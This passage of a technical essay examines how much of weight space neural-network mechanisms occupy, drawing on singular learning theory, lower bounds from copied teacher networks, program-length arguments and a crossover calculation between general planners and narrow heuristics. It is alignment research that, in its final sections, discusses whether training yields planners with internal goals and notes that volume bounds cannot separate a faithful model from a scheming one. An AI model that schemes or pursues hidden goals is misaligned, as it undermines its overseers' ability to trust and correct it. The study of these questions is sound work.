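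A mechanism that uses more units can be arranged in more ways, but this hardly affects the result. In a network with 1,000 such units, if a mechanism needs 21 of them instead of 20, the extra unit can be any of the remaining 980. Reversing the signs of all that unit's weights leaves its contribution unchanged, which doubles the number of arrangements. Together these give a factor of 1,960, which is negligible next to 10²⁰⁰.

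The single outgoing weight matters much more, because setting that one weight to zero is enough to make the unit idle. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer. The bound confirms the value of 1/2 for the idle unit and also covers units with several outgoing weights. An idle unit then adds at most half the number of its incoming or outgoing weights, whichever is smaller, because setting either group to zero removes the unit's effect. With 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, an idle unit adds up to 50 to λ and a fully used one up to 100. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, these correspond to volume factors of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The idle unit still occupies far more volume, but half of its weights are now constrained even though it does nothing.

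A ReLU can also be idle because it is off for every training input, and then it adds nothing to λ. Requiring this multiplies the volume by the probability that the initial weights leave the unit off for every input, a factor that doesn't depend on the tolerance.

### How a mechanism frees parameters

Idle units are the most obvious source of free parameters, but *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three patterns in a working network that also free parameters. The paper defines the effective parameter count as 2λ, which equals the number of constrained directions in ordinary cases but need not be a whole number. For example, it is one half for the loss w⁴.

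Their definition of λ uses a behavioural loss instead of the training loss. The behavioural loss is the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original on the training data. It is always zero for the original network, so the definition works even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the training loss. The definition also excludes parameter settings that achieve the same average training loss by making different mistakes.

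All three patterns occur in the small network v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x) with four positive weights. Both units are on exactly when x is positive, so the output is (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·max(0, x). The output depends on the weights only through the number v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, so the weights can vary along three of their four dimensions without changing it.

Linearly dependent activations give the network one free direction. The two units' activations are always multiples of each other, so lowering v₂ can offset a rise in v₁. In larger networks, each linear dependence among a layer's activations frees one direction for every unit in the next layer, because each of those units has its own incoming weights. For example, if two neighbouring layers have 100 units each and the earlier layer's activations span only 60 dimensions, the 40 dependences free 4,000 of the 10,000 directions for the weights between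 the layers.

Another free direction comes from linear dependence among the gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each unit's input. In the example, these derivatives are v₁ and v₂ when the units are on and zero when they are off, so they are multiples of each other too, and w₁ can rise if w₂ falls. In general, if later layers don't depend on some combination of the units' inputs, the weights that feed this combination have no effect. Each such dependence flattens one direction for every unit in the preceding layer. In the extreme case, the idle tanh unit's outgoing weight is zero, so the output doesn't depend on the unit and all 100 incoming weights are free. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that dependent gradients guarantee only zero curvature. In the network (wx)², the derivative also vanishes at w = 0, but moving w still raises the loss.

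The last free direction exists because the two ReLUs turn on for the same inputs. The researchers call such units synchronised. Because synchronised units switch on and off together, the weights before and after them behave like a single linear map. In the example, both incoming weights can grow by some factor while both outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. If w₂ were negative, the second unit would turn on for negative x instead. The output would then have a separate slope on each side of zero, so it would depend on two numbers instead of one.

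A block of s synchronised units frees as many as s² directions, or fewer if dependent activations or gradients already account for some of them. A layer of 100 units that all switch differently has 100 such directions, which are the usual rescalings of each unit. Ten blocks of ten units have 1,000, and a single block of 100 has 10,000. Similarly, a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, have more free directions if two heads always attend to the same positions. For heads of dimension 64, each such pair adds as many as 8,192 free directions to the 4,096 that every head has anyway.

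Dependent activations and gradients mean that a mechanism represents few separate variables, and synchronised units mean that it performs few distinct nonlinear operations. Both properties therefore give a mechanism a large volume. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a layer that only transforms its inputs linearly need not raise the effective parameter count. Layers in which a mechanism computes something new do raise it, but a mechanism isn't at a disadvantage merely because its results have to pass through many layers.

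The researchers don't claim that their list is complete, and they derive most of the counts only for fully connected networks. Exact dependences never occur in trained networks, so they suggest counting a direction of the activations as unused if its typical size is below √ε. Changing free weights could still alter the output on new inputs. Weight decay, a common practice that pulls weights towards zero during training, limits this danger because it tends to remove weights that respond to variation absent from the training data.

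### Modules that interact little

Two directions can each be free separately but not together. With the loss a²b², either weight can move away from the centre of the cross without raising the loss while the other stays at zero, but moving both far from zero raises it. The effective parameter count is therefore 1, instead of the 0 that two fully free directions would give. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such free directions as interacting. Under the loss w₁², by contrast, w₂ and w₃ can take any values together, so each lowers the effective parameter count by one.

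This leads to an argument that networks made of separate modules occupy more of weight space. If two modules share no variables, moving along a free direction in one can't affect the free directions in the other, so the network keeps the free directions of both. If the second module depends on variables computed in the first, some changes inside the first will disturb the second. Only changes that preserve the shared variables are certain to remain free, so each shared variable adds a constraint.

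The number of free directions a connection removes depends on the logarithm of its strength. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a connection with a weight of 1 removes the full number, a weight of 0.1 removes half as many, and a weight of 0.01 or less removes none. Two independent connections of strength 0.1 therefore remove as many free directions as one of strength 1. This calculation assumes that each shared variable would remove about the same number of free directions at full strength, and the researchers offer it only as a rough starting point.

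The argument compares otherwise similar networks and holds the weights between modules fixed. The researchers acknowledge that there may be far more non-modular solutions, or that modularity may raise the effective parameter count for some other reason. Duplication could be one such reason. If two modules need the same intermediate result, they can compute it separately, which keeps them independent but uses twice as many constrained parameters, or share it, which saves parameters but creates a connection. Sharing leaves more volume if the result takes many parameters to compute. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a planner occupies more volume than heuristics, because unrelated heuristics are highly modular, while a planner that serves many purposes shares its work but has many connections.

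### The Local Interaction Basis

The same group tried to use these ideas to find the mechanisms of trained networks. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues rewrite the activations of each layer in new coordinates. Their method first discards directions in which the activations hardly vary, then those that don't affect the next layer. This removes the redundancy that comes from dependent activations and gradients. The method also rotates the axes so that, ideally, each one affects only a few in the next layer. They hoped the remaining structure would be sparse, modular and easy to interpret. They compared their method with principal component analysis, a standard method based only on how much the activations vary.

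The method had some success on small networks. In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, principal component analysis left about 14 directions in the middle layer that appeared irrelevant to the output, while the new method left three. The new coordinates also needed fewer connections to keep 99.9% accuracy in all five models across the attention layer, but in only three across the following layer. The researchers selected the model with the clearest result, in which the modules mostly corresponded to the separate frequencies that the network uses for addition. The other models had less distinct modules.

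They also trained five small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. The new coordinates needed fewer connections in every layer of every network. In the network they examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A single direction in each layer accounted for almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. When they set this direction to its typical value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had identified its function.

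The method didn't help much with language models. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters by the researchers' count, they could remove 80 to 95% of the connections with either method while raising the loss by no more than 0.1. The new method was slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. Sparsity improved more consistently in the much smaller TinyStories-1M. The directions didn't become easier to interpret in either model, and the researchers found no modules. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the group did the work, called this mostly a negative result.

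The researchers suspect they were wrong to assume a layer has no more features than dimensions. Networks can apparently represent more features than dimensions by letting features overlap, as long as only a few are active at once. This is called superposition, and it means no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own axis. A commenter on Apollo's summary suggested another cause, which is that some operations in attention saturate, so small changes don't affect them and gradients miss their influence. A reply reported that averaging the gradients over larger changes had given similar results.

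The experiments never measured volume, so their failure doesn't refute the link between volume and constrained parameters. But it casts doubt on any attempt to explain a language model's effective parameter count by redundancies that hold over the whole dataset. With superposition, much of the freedom to vary parameters would exist only on some inputs, just as a heuristic's parameters are free to vary on inputs the heuristic doesn't handle. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) pursues this possibility by searching for directions in weight space that can be removed on some inputs without changing the output.

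### The limit and real tolerances

Watanabe's law describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. Training uses finite data and stops after finitely many steps, so the basins that matter have a finite width. At such widths the constant c, which is negligible in the limit, can matter as much as λ.

In the tanh example, 10⁻²⁰² is the volume of a box with 101 sides of length 0.01. If the basin is instead a 101-dimensional ball of radius 0.01, its volume is about 10⁻²⁴², which makes the used unit even rarer. Small curvatures make it less rare. If the task requires an outgoing weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the incoming weights have a tenth of the influence on the output, so their windows are ten times wider. The table shows how much using the unit reduces the volume for several outgoing weights, again treating the basin as a box and letting each incoming weight range over an interval of length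 1.

| Outgoing weight the task requires | λ in the limit | Factor at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101/2 | 10⁻²⁰² |
| 0.1 | 101/2 | 10⁻¹⁰² |
| 0.01 | 101/2 | 10⁻² |
| 0 | 1/2 | 10⁻² |

As the tolerance goes to zero, λ separates a unit that is exactly idle from one that contributes at all. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.01 is effectively idle, even though its λ is 101/2. Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so nearly every unit could count as fully used under the limiting value.

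Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring λ at a chosen tolerance, as the rate at which the volume shrinks there. They illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small coefficient (not the constant in the volume law). The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. At tolerances well above c⁴, the fourth power dominates and λ is close to 1/4; well below c⁴, the square dominates and λ is 1/2. (The paper places the change at c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.) If c is 0.01, the change happens around 10⁻⁸, so the limiting value of 1/2 would be misleading at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. *Learning Capacity* (2023) proposes a related measure, which Lau and colleagues describe as a version of λ for a finite number of examples.

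Even λ at the right tolerance doesn't determine the basin's volume, because the volume also depends on how fast the basin shrank at all larger tolerances. For the unit with an outgoing weight of 0.1, the incoming weights are free until the tolerance falls to 10⁻², so λ is 1/2 above that tolerance and 101/2 below it. At 10⁻⁴, the unit therefore has the same λ as one with an outgoing weight of 1, but its basin is 10¹⁰⁰ times larger.

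The choice of tolerance is also an open problem, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, who suggest that it should depend on the question. For networks trained on the same task from different starting weights, for example, the tolerance could match the typical variation between them. The choice can reverse a comparison between a mechanism with many weak constraints and one with a few strong ones.

λ also doesn't depend on where a solution lies in the initialisation distribution, as long as the probability density there isn't zero. A mechanism that needs 20 weights to be three standard deviations from the centre has the same λ as one that needs them near the centre, but its volume is about 10³⁹ times smaller.

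## Proven lower bounds: a small network or short program inside a large network

Since the learning coefficient doesn't determine a basin's volume, a more direct method is to describe a set of weight settings that all implement a mechanism, then calculate how much of weight space the set fills. Other settings may also implement the mechanism, so the result is a lower bound on its volume. Such bounds have been proven for small networks copied into larger ones, but the proofs for short programs are less complete.

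### A narrow network inside a wide one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on the probability that a wide network with random parameters computes exactly the same function as a narrow network of the same depth. The narrow network, called the teacher, gives the correct yes-or-no label for every input. Each parameter of the wide network, called the student, takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

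Suppose the teacher has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output, which makes 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 weights. The student has the same inputs and output but 100 units in each hidden layer, so it has 1,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 11,100 weights. To copy the teacher, the student uses ten units in each hidden layer as the teacher's units, and the 210 weights that connect these units to each other, the inputs and the output take the teacher's values.

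The other 90 units in each hidden layer are spare and must not affect the output. Each spare unit in the first hidden layer has a weight into each of the ten copied units in the second, so 900 weights must be zero. Each spare unit in the second hidden layer has one weight into the output, so another 90 must be zero. Together with the 210 weights of the small network itself, the copy constrains 1,200 weights. The remaining 9,900 all lead into spare units, and they can take any value because those units cannot affect the output.

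The 21 biases of the copied units and the output must also match, which brings the total to 1,221 parameters. If each parameter can take 16 values, a random student is a copy of the teacher with probability at least 16⁻¹²²¹, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁷⁰. The probability of drawing one particular setting of all 11,301 parameters is about 10⁻¹³⁶⁰⁸.

Most of the constraints in this example only turn off spare units. This takes fewer constraints if every unit has a scale parameter that multiplies its weighted input, as in many practical networks. In a network without biases, setting 180 scales to zero has the same effect as setting the 990 weights to zero. With biases, a unit whose scale is zero still outputs a constant unless its bias is also zero, so turning off the spare units takes 360 constraints. Adding the teacher's weights and the scales and biases of the other units brings the total to 612. This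 construction requires units that output zero when their input is zero, as ReLU and tanh units do.

The count covers only one placement of the teacher. The teacher's units could take any positions in the student's hidden layers, which allows up to about 4 × 10³⁹ placements. With 16 values per parameter, counting all of these placements would offset at most 33 of the 1,221 constraints.

### How much data the bound saves

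Buzaglo and colleagues use the probability of a copy to bound the amount of data needed for good performance on new inputs. They assume training by guess and check, which draws random students until one labels every training example correctly. A copy of the teacher would do so, so if a random student is a copy with probability p, the procedure should stop within about 1/p draws. The chosen student therefore comes from a list of about 1/p candidates that doesn't depend on the training data.

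A student that gives the wrong label on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). With about 1/p candidates, a bad student is unlikely to get through once e^(−εN) is much smaller than p. The exact result is that

N = (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using natural logarithms. The table applies this to the example, with 16 values per parameter, an error of at most 10% and a confidence of 95%.

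| Student | Parameters, including biases and scales | Constrained by the copy | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units per hidden layer | 11,301 | 1,221 | 34,000 |
| 100 units, with scales | 11,502 | 612 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 units per hidden layer | 1,013,001 | 11,121 | 308,000 |
| 1,000 units, with scales | 1,015,002 | 4,212 | 117,000 |

A standard bound that counts all the parameters of the smallest student would require about 313,000 examples instead of 34,000. The difference comes entirely from the free parameters. A wider student requires more examples because each extra unit must be silenced, but the number of constraints grows only linearly with width, while the number of parameters grows quadratically.

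The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which nobody can check directly for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to account for the performance of two image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The teacher could have up to about 241,000 parameters for ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, and about 159,000 for ResNet50, which has an error of 25%. Networks of these sizes can compute complicated functions, but the researchers point out that standard training might fail to find such a teacher even if it exists.

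They also prove a continuous-weight version for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. In this version, each teacher weight can vary over a wider range when the margin is larger. The margin is how far the training examples lie from the boundaries at which the teacher's units switch. With inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, however, they found margins close to the limit of numerical precision, so this version did no better than the one that restricts weights to a fixed set of values.

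How common small solutions are also depends on how the network turns parameters into functions. The researchers sampled solutions to a problem with only one non-zero coefficient, using a linear model whose coefficients are products of several weights. Products of two or three weights gave little improvement over a single weight, but longer products favoured sparse solutions.

### Short programs and unused bits

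Buzaglo and colleagues explain the general principle with strings of bits. Suppose every program is a string of C random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. Any bits can follow a program that needs 100 bits, marker included, so it occupies at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all strings. A program that needs 120 bits is guaranteed only 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times less. The ignored bits play the same role as free weights. If the strings had no unused part and each valid program appeared exactly once, all programs would be equally probable, regardless of length.

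*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses this principle to connect singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that performs it. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that starts with a probability for every program, higher for shorter ones, and updates on the data. If a program of C bits generates the labels, the method's total prediction error over any number of examples exceeds the unavoidable error by at most C bits.

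Noise in the labels adds to the unavoidable error. If a tenth of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, even a perfect predictor loses about 0.47 bits per example. The noise doesn't change the program's share of the strings, so the penalty for not knowing the program in advance is still at most C bits.

Running time matters more, because a real learner cannot wait indefinitely for a program to finish. Bushnaq therefore stops every program after a fixed number of steps and limits its memory. Short programs that exceed either limit are excluded, so the best remaining program may be much longer than the shortest one overall. The bound still holds for any program within the limits, but if that program predicts imperfectly, its extra errors are added to the bound.

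Bushnaq proves a bound of the same form for neural networks, with volume in weight space in place of program length. If a share 2⁻ᴷ of weight space gives predicted log-probabilities within ε bits of those at some setting w* on every possible input, a Bayesian learner's total error over N examples exceeds that of w* by at most K + Nε bits. With K = 1,000, N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the excess is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.11 bits per example. Because the match must hold on every possible input, the bound applies even if the inputs change after training, but the qualifying share of weight space is smaller than it would be if the match had to hold only on typical training data.

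### The missing step from programs to weights

To show that a short program occupies a large volume of weight space, we need more than these two bounds. We also need a network that can store the program in its weights and run it, while leaving the remaining weights free. Bushnaq only conjectures that networks can do this, and thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. An ordinary network without loops is a poor candidate because, as *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* notes in a footnote, it needs a large circuit for a short program that runs for a long time.

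Transformers that feed their outputs back in as new inputs are better candidates, because they can repeat a computation. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that such a transformer, with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision, can simulate any computer program if it can read a long enough text. A single transformer of this kind can run every program when given the program as part of its input, so the proof doesn't show how many weight settings contain a given program.

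Bushnaq had trouble storing a program in few parameters. In his construction, some units hold the bits of the program and the rest are spare. A large negative bias keeps a spare ReLU switched off, but its other weights must still be small enough not to switch it on, so they aren't completely free. In the comments on *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, he gave a draft bound in which each bit of program uses several parameters, and the number grows with the width of the network. He hoped to reduce this to one parameter per bit, but had not done so when he published the later post. With one 8-bit parameter per bit of program, shortening a program by 10 bits would raise the lower bound on its volume by a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

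Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a link in the opposite direction, from volume to short descriptions. They build a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner by picking a region of parameter space at random and narrowing it as it produces more data. The program narrows the region fast enough that the error in the log-probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 however long the program runs, so the probability it gives to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the learner's.

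Solomonoff induction includes this program, so if a model fits the data with a low learning coefficient λ, the data have a short code. The λ log n term in the code length grows with the model's complexity, and describing the model itself adds a constant length. The proof covers models whose parameters are bounded and whose probabilities never come too close to zero. But the result is only an upper bound on the code length, so the shortest code may be much shorter. A very short program could therefore generate data that a network can fit only with high-λ solutions.

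*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) studies looped networks with fixed-precision weights. It equates the smallest possible total size of the weights, which in this setting amounts to the number of non-zero weights, with Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. This supports the idea that penalising large weights favours short programs. It doesn't establish that short programs occupy more volume, because a weight that has to be zero adds nothing to the total size but is still constrained. In the plain student network, 990 of the 1,200 constrained weights had to be zero.

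*Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that the ideal theory will explain the biases of neural networks. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so any predictor that can actually run must use some computable measure of description length instead. On that view, the useful question is which descriptions a particular architecture makes short.

### Programs with the same outputs but different volumes

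The link from short programs to large volume has been proved in a different setting, where the parameters describe a program directly. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules, and a universal Turing machine can run any other machine by reading its rules from a tape. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) allows these rules to be uncertain, so that programs become points in a continuous space, and shows that Kolmogorov complexity gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient in this space. Unused entries in the rules can vary without changing what the program does, just as unused bits can.

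*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) uses the same kind of space to compare different programs for one task. Each entry on the tape has a probability that the universal machine misreads it each time it reads it. At an ordinary program, all these probabilities are zero. Moving away from that point makes errors possible, and the loss rises to the extent that they change the final answer.

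For each entry i and input x, Murfet and Troiani count the single misreadings of entry i that would make the answer wrong. The curvature involving entries i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs, where gᵢ(x) is this count. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for neural networks, with these counts in place of gradient features. An entry that never affects the answer has a count of zero and produces no curvature. If two entries matter only on different inputs, the average product of their counts is zero, so separate branches of a program appear as separate blocks in the Hessian.

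Two programs can therefore give the same answers and still have basins of different shapes. Suppose one program reads an entry once and gets it wrong with probability w. Its loss is approximately w², so λ is 1/2. Another program reads the entry three times and takes the majority result. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which happens with probability about 3w². Its loss is approximately 9w⁴, so λ is 1/4. At a loss tolerance of 10⁻⁴, w can be as large as 0.01 in the first program and about 0.06 in the second.

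The voting procedure needs its own rules, but the longer program can still have a lower λ. Suppose the first program has 100 entries that each constrain a separate direction, so its λ is 50. The second protects all 100 by voting, which reduces their contribution to 25, and uses 20 further unprotected entries, which add 10. Its λ is 35, although it is a fifth longer. With 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would favour the second program by a factor of about 10⁶⁰, ignoring constant factors.

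Murfet had drawn the same conclusion in *Simple versus Short*, which warns that Bayesian learning is not just biased towards short descriptions. He repeated the point in his comments on Bushnaq's sketch, saying that program length can bound λ from above but error correction can make λ much lower. The number of entries a program uses is therefore not enough to predict its volume, even among programs that behave identically.

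Murfet and Troiani's results concern Turing machines, and the geometry depends on which universal machine is used, how errors enter, and how many steps are allowed. Murfet and Troiani also caution that terms other than λ may matter for programs. But their work shows that volume can depend on more than the function a system computes.

### Why lower bounds do not rank mechanisms

A lower bound on a compact mechanism's volume doesn't show how much volume other mechanisms have. In the plain student with 100 units per hidden layer, the copy of the teacher constrains 1,221 parameters. Another mechanism might appear to constrain 1,500. With 16 values per parameter, its lower bound would be about 10³³⁶ times smaller. But if 300 of those parameters are actually free because they don't affect any output, the mechanism constrains only 1,200 and has about 10²⁵ times as much volume as the lower bound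 for the copy.

A rival mechanism may also gain volume from weights that compensate for one another, from many possible placements, or from error correction. Finding more free directions in the compact mechanism could then reverse the order again. Proving that one mechanism has more volume than another requires a lower bound on the first volume and an upper bound on the second. The upper bound is much harder to obtain because it must account for every setting that implements the rival. Upper bounds on λ, such as Kurumadani's for networks with one hidden layer, don't provide it. A lower λ means more volume at small tolerances, so these results bound the volume from below.

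Buzaglo and colleagues also obtain an upper bound on the volume of one class of competing students, those that fit the training data but often fail on new inputs of the same kind. In the plain student with 100 units per hidden layer, 50,000 examples are enough to ensure that students with an error of 10% or more occupy less than 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the volume that fits the data. This holds for all but a similarly small fraction of possible training sets.

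The theorem behind that bound treats a mechanism as equivalent to the teacher if it gives the right answer on every input of the kind used in training. How the mechanism works internally and what it does on other inputs don't matter. So the bound cannot distinguish a planner from a set of heuristics, or a faithful model from a scheming one, if both solve the whole training task. The small teacher guarantees a minimum total volume for all the equivalent mechanisms, but any one of them could account for most of that volume.

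## Informal argument: one general planner against many narrow heuristics

The proven bounds leave open whether a general-purpose planner occupies more volume in weight space than a set of narrow heuristics, such as some of the circuits researchers have found in real models. A planner takes a goal and a situation and works out what to do. People who expect training to produce planners often argue that one planner needs fewer parameters than a large collection of heuristics, and therefore has more volume.

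### The case for compactness

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument without mentioning volume. It focuses on networks that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Whether a system counts as doing this depends only on its internal computation, so a bottle cap doesn't count, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

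The informal argument is that training generally favours less complex mechanisms, and that a planner is a compressed form of the behaviour it produces. Suppose the task is to find a way through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general method for finding paths has a fairly short description that stays the same however long the maze is. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it had only seen one.

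The general planner's advantage depends on the task. Chess has far too many positions to list a move for each, but looking ahead through possible moves works in all of them. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules. A network that must reproduce random labels gains nothing from a general method, because the labels share no structure.

Hubinger and colleagues list several possible sources of the preference for simplicity, including penalties on large weights and architectures that reuse weights. The volume hypothesis would add another, since it implies that training tends to find mechanisms that leave more parameters free.

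Supporters of the volume version also see a reason to expect a planner that accepts many different goals, which is that planning usually involves solving smaller planning problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can plan a drive to Sacramento and then another from there. A planner that accepts any start and destination can use the same parameters for both parts, while a planner built only for Seattle needs other parameters for the first part. If this is right, the goal component, the part of the weights that specifies the planner's goal, can be small and separate from the rest.

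### A crossover calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real network. Suppose a planner constrains 10,000 parameters and its goal constrains another 50, while each heuristic constrains 200 and handles one kind of situation. As in the basic sum, each constrained parameter has a window 1/100 as wide as its range.

With 50 kinds of situation, the heuristics constrain 10,000 parameters and the planner 10,050, so the heuristics have 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, times the planner's volume. With 51 kinds, the heuristics constrain 10,200 parameters, and the planner has 10³⁰⁰ times their volume. With 100 kinds, the planner has 10¹⁹⁹⁰⁰ times their volume. The crossover is sharp because each additional heuristic divides the heuristics' volume by 10⁴⁰⁰.

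The figure of 50 parameters for the goal matches an estimate by Carlsmith in *Simplicity arguments*. He imagines a model that already has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts, any of which could serve as a goal. A string of 50 bits can pick out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit, a pointer to the goal needs 50 parameters. Tripling this number would leave the crossover at 51, so the size of the goal hardly affects the comparison with heuristics. Whether having an internal goal reduces volume compared with having no goal is a separate dispute.

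The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the planner stays the same size however many kinds of situation there are, while the heuristics' total size grows in proportion to that number. It also assumes that all the windows are equally narrow, which is unlikely if each heuristic is active on only a small part of the data.

### How often a heuristic is active

Suppose each heuristic is active on only 1% of inputs. By the volume formula of McDougall and colleagues, each of its parameters can then vary over 1/10 of its range instead of 1/100, so a heuristic reduces the volume by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. The planner still reduces it by a factor of 10²⁰¹⁰⁰, because it works on every input. The planner therefore occupies more of weight space only when it replaces at least 101 heuristics, up from 51.

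This correction may overly favor the heuristics. Some of a heuristic's parameters determine when it is active, and if they vary too much, the heuristic could switch on for inputs it doesn't handle and make the output worse. If 40 of the 200 parameters must stay within the narrow window for this reason, the crossover falls to 84.

The calculation also assumes that each parameter can use the whole tolerance by itself. If all the parameters vary at once, their errors add up, and the acceptable settings fill an ellipsoid instead of a box. An ellipsoid fills a smaller share of its surrounding box in higher dimensions, so this correction shrinks the volume more for the mechanism with more constrained parameters. If all 200 parameters of each heuristic have the wider window, the crossover moves from 101 heuristics to 68.

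The size of the correction also depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance that made the planner's windows a millionth of the range, the heuristics' windows would be a hundred-thousandth, and the crossover in the box calculation would be at 61. At the original tolerance, a heuristic active on only one input in 10,000 would have windows as wide as the whole range. All its parameters would count as free, because the network would stay within the tolerance even without that heuristic.

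So rare use helps heuristics most when the tolerance is loose. The planner still overtakes them in these examples, but rare use can double the number of situations the task must contain before this happens.

### Shared parts and reused weights

Other changes to the example have larger effects, in both directions. The table gives the number of constrained parameters for k kinds of situation, with every window reset to 1/100 of the range.

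| Change to the example | Planner | Heuristics | Planner has more volume from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,050 | 200k | 51 kinds |
| Heuristics share 120 of their 200 parameters | 10,050 | 120 + 80k | 125 kinds |
| Planner needs 30 heuristics of its own | 16,050 | 200k | 81 kinds |
| Planner needs 100 parameters for each kind | 10,050 + 100k | 200k | 101 kinds |
| Planner repeats one 1,000-parameter step ten times | 1,050 | 200k | 6 kinds |
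| Network needs 8,000 of the planner's parameters anyway | 10,050 | 8,000 + 200k | 11 kinds |

Heuristics can share parameters when they need the same intermediate results. For example, many driving heuristics depend on where the other cars are, and one circuit can compute this for all of them. The heuristics gain a further advantage when their unshared parameters are rarely active. If the 120 shared parameters are active on every input and the other 80 on only 1%, the planner overtakes the heuristics only when there are at least 249 kinds of situation.

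With enough sharing, the two mechanisms also become harder to distinguish. A network could have one compact circuit that works out a suitable goal for each situation, and another that plans for whatever goal it receives. The network's goals would depend on the situation, as in a collection of heuristics, but it would still plan. A compact planner therefore need not have a single fixed goal.

Planners can need heuristics too. The best programs for chess and Go that Hubinger and colleagues discuss combine a hand-written search through possible moves with learned heuristics for choosing which moves to examine. If a few such heuristics help with many kinds of situation, the crossover still happens, but at a larger number of kinds. If the planner instead needs c parameters for each kind, the crossover is at about 10,050/(200 − c) kinds. There is no crossover once c reaches 200, because the planner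 then needs a full heuristic for every kind of situation in addition to its own parameters.

The same formula applies to knowledge. A planner needs to know how the world works to predict what its plans will do, and different situations may require different facts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a planner needs less stored knowledge if it can work out the important features of its environment when it encounters them. A maze's walls are all visible in the input, but a description of a patient leaves out most of the relevant facts about the disease, so both a planner and a set of heuristics must store those facts.

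Reusing weights has the largest effect in the table. Planning involves repeating similar steps, and an ordinary network needs separate parameters for each repetition. A recurrent network needs only one set of parameters for the step, because it feeds its internal state back into the same weights. The same is true of a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back.

In the last row, the task requires most of the planner. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could happen when a network has to predict people. People often plan, so predicting them may require the ability to plan, which the network could also use to choose its own outputs. They note that this could apply to any task whose training data come from people, including ordinary text. The network would then need the parameters for most of the planner, whichever mechanism chooses its own outputs.

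### The number of places a circuit can sit

Another argument for heuristics is that they can be placed in the network in more ways. Suppose a task can be solved either by one circuit ten layers deep or by two circuits, each five layers deep, that work side by side. Both solutions constrain the same number of parameters. In a network with 20 layers, the deep circuit can begin at any of the first 11 layers. Each shallow circuit can begin at any of the first 16, independently of the other, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to place the pair. The parallel solution therefore has about 23 times as many placements and about 23 times the volume in weight space.

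When windows are 1/100 of the range, constraining a single parameter reduces the volume by a factor of 100. A factor of 23 is equivalent to constraining only about two-thirds of one parameter. It is therefore weak evidence for the strong bias towards shallow, parallel mechanisms that some critics of the view that training will produce scheming models attribute to networks.

The count assumes that a circuit must occupy neighbouring layers. In transformers and many other modern networks, each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers can read, so a circuit can skip layers. A sequence of ten steps then has 184,756 possible placements in 20 layers, and two independent sequences of five steps have about 240 million. The parallel solution now has about 1,300 times as many placements, but constraining only about one and a half more parameters would cancel that advantage.

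The advantage grows with the number of circuits. If 51 heuristics each need five layers and the planner needs ten, being able to skip layers gives the heuristics about 10²⁰⁸ times as many placements as the planner. This offsets 104 constrained parameters, but 51 heuristics constrain 150 more parameters than the planner, so the crossover stays at 51. Placement could determine which of two mechanisms occupies more weight space if they are almost equal in size. Otherwise, the number of parameters matters far more, and any strong bias towards shallow circuits would have to come from something else.

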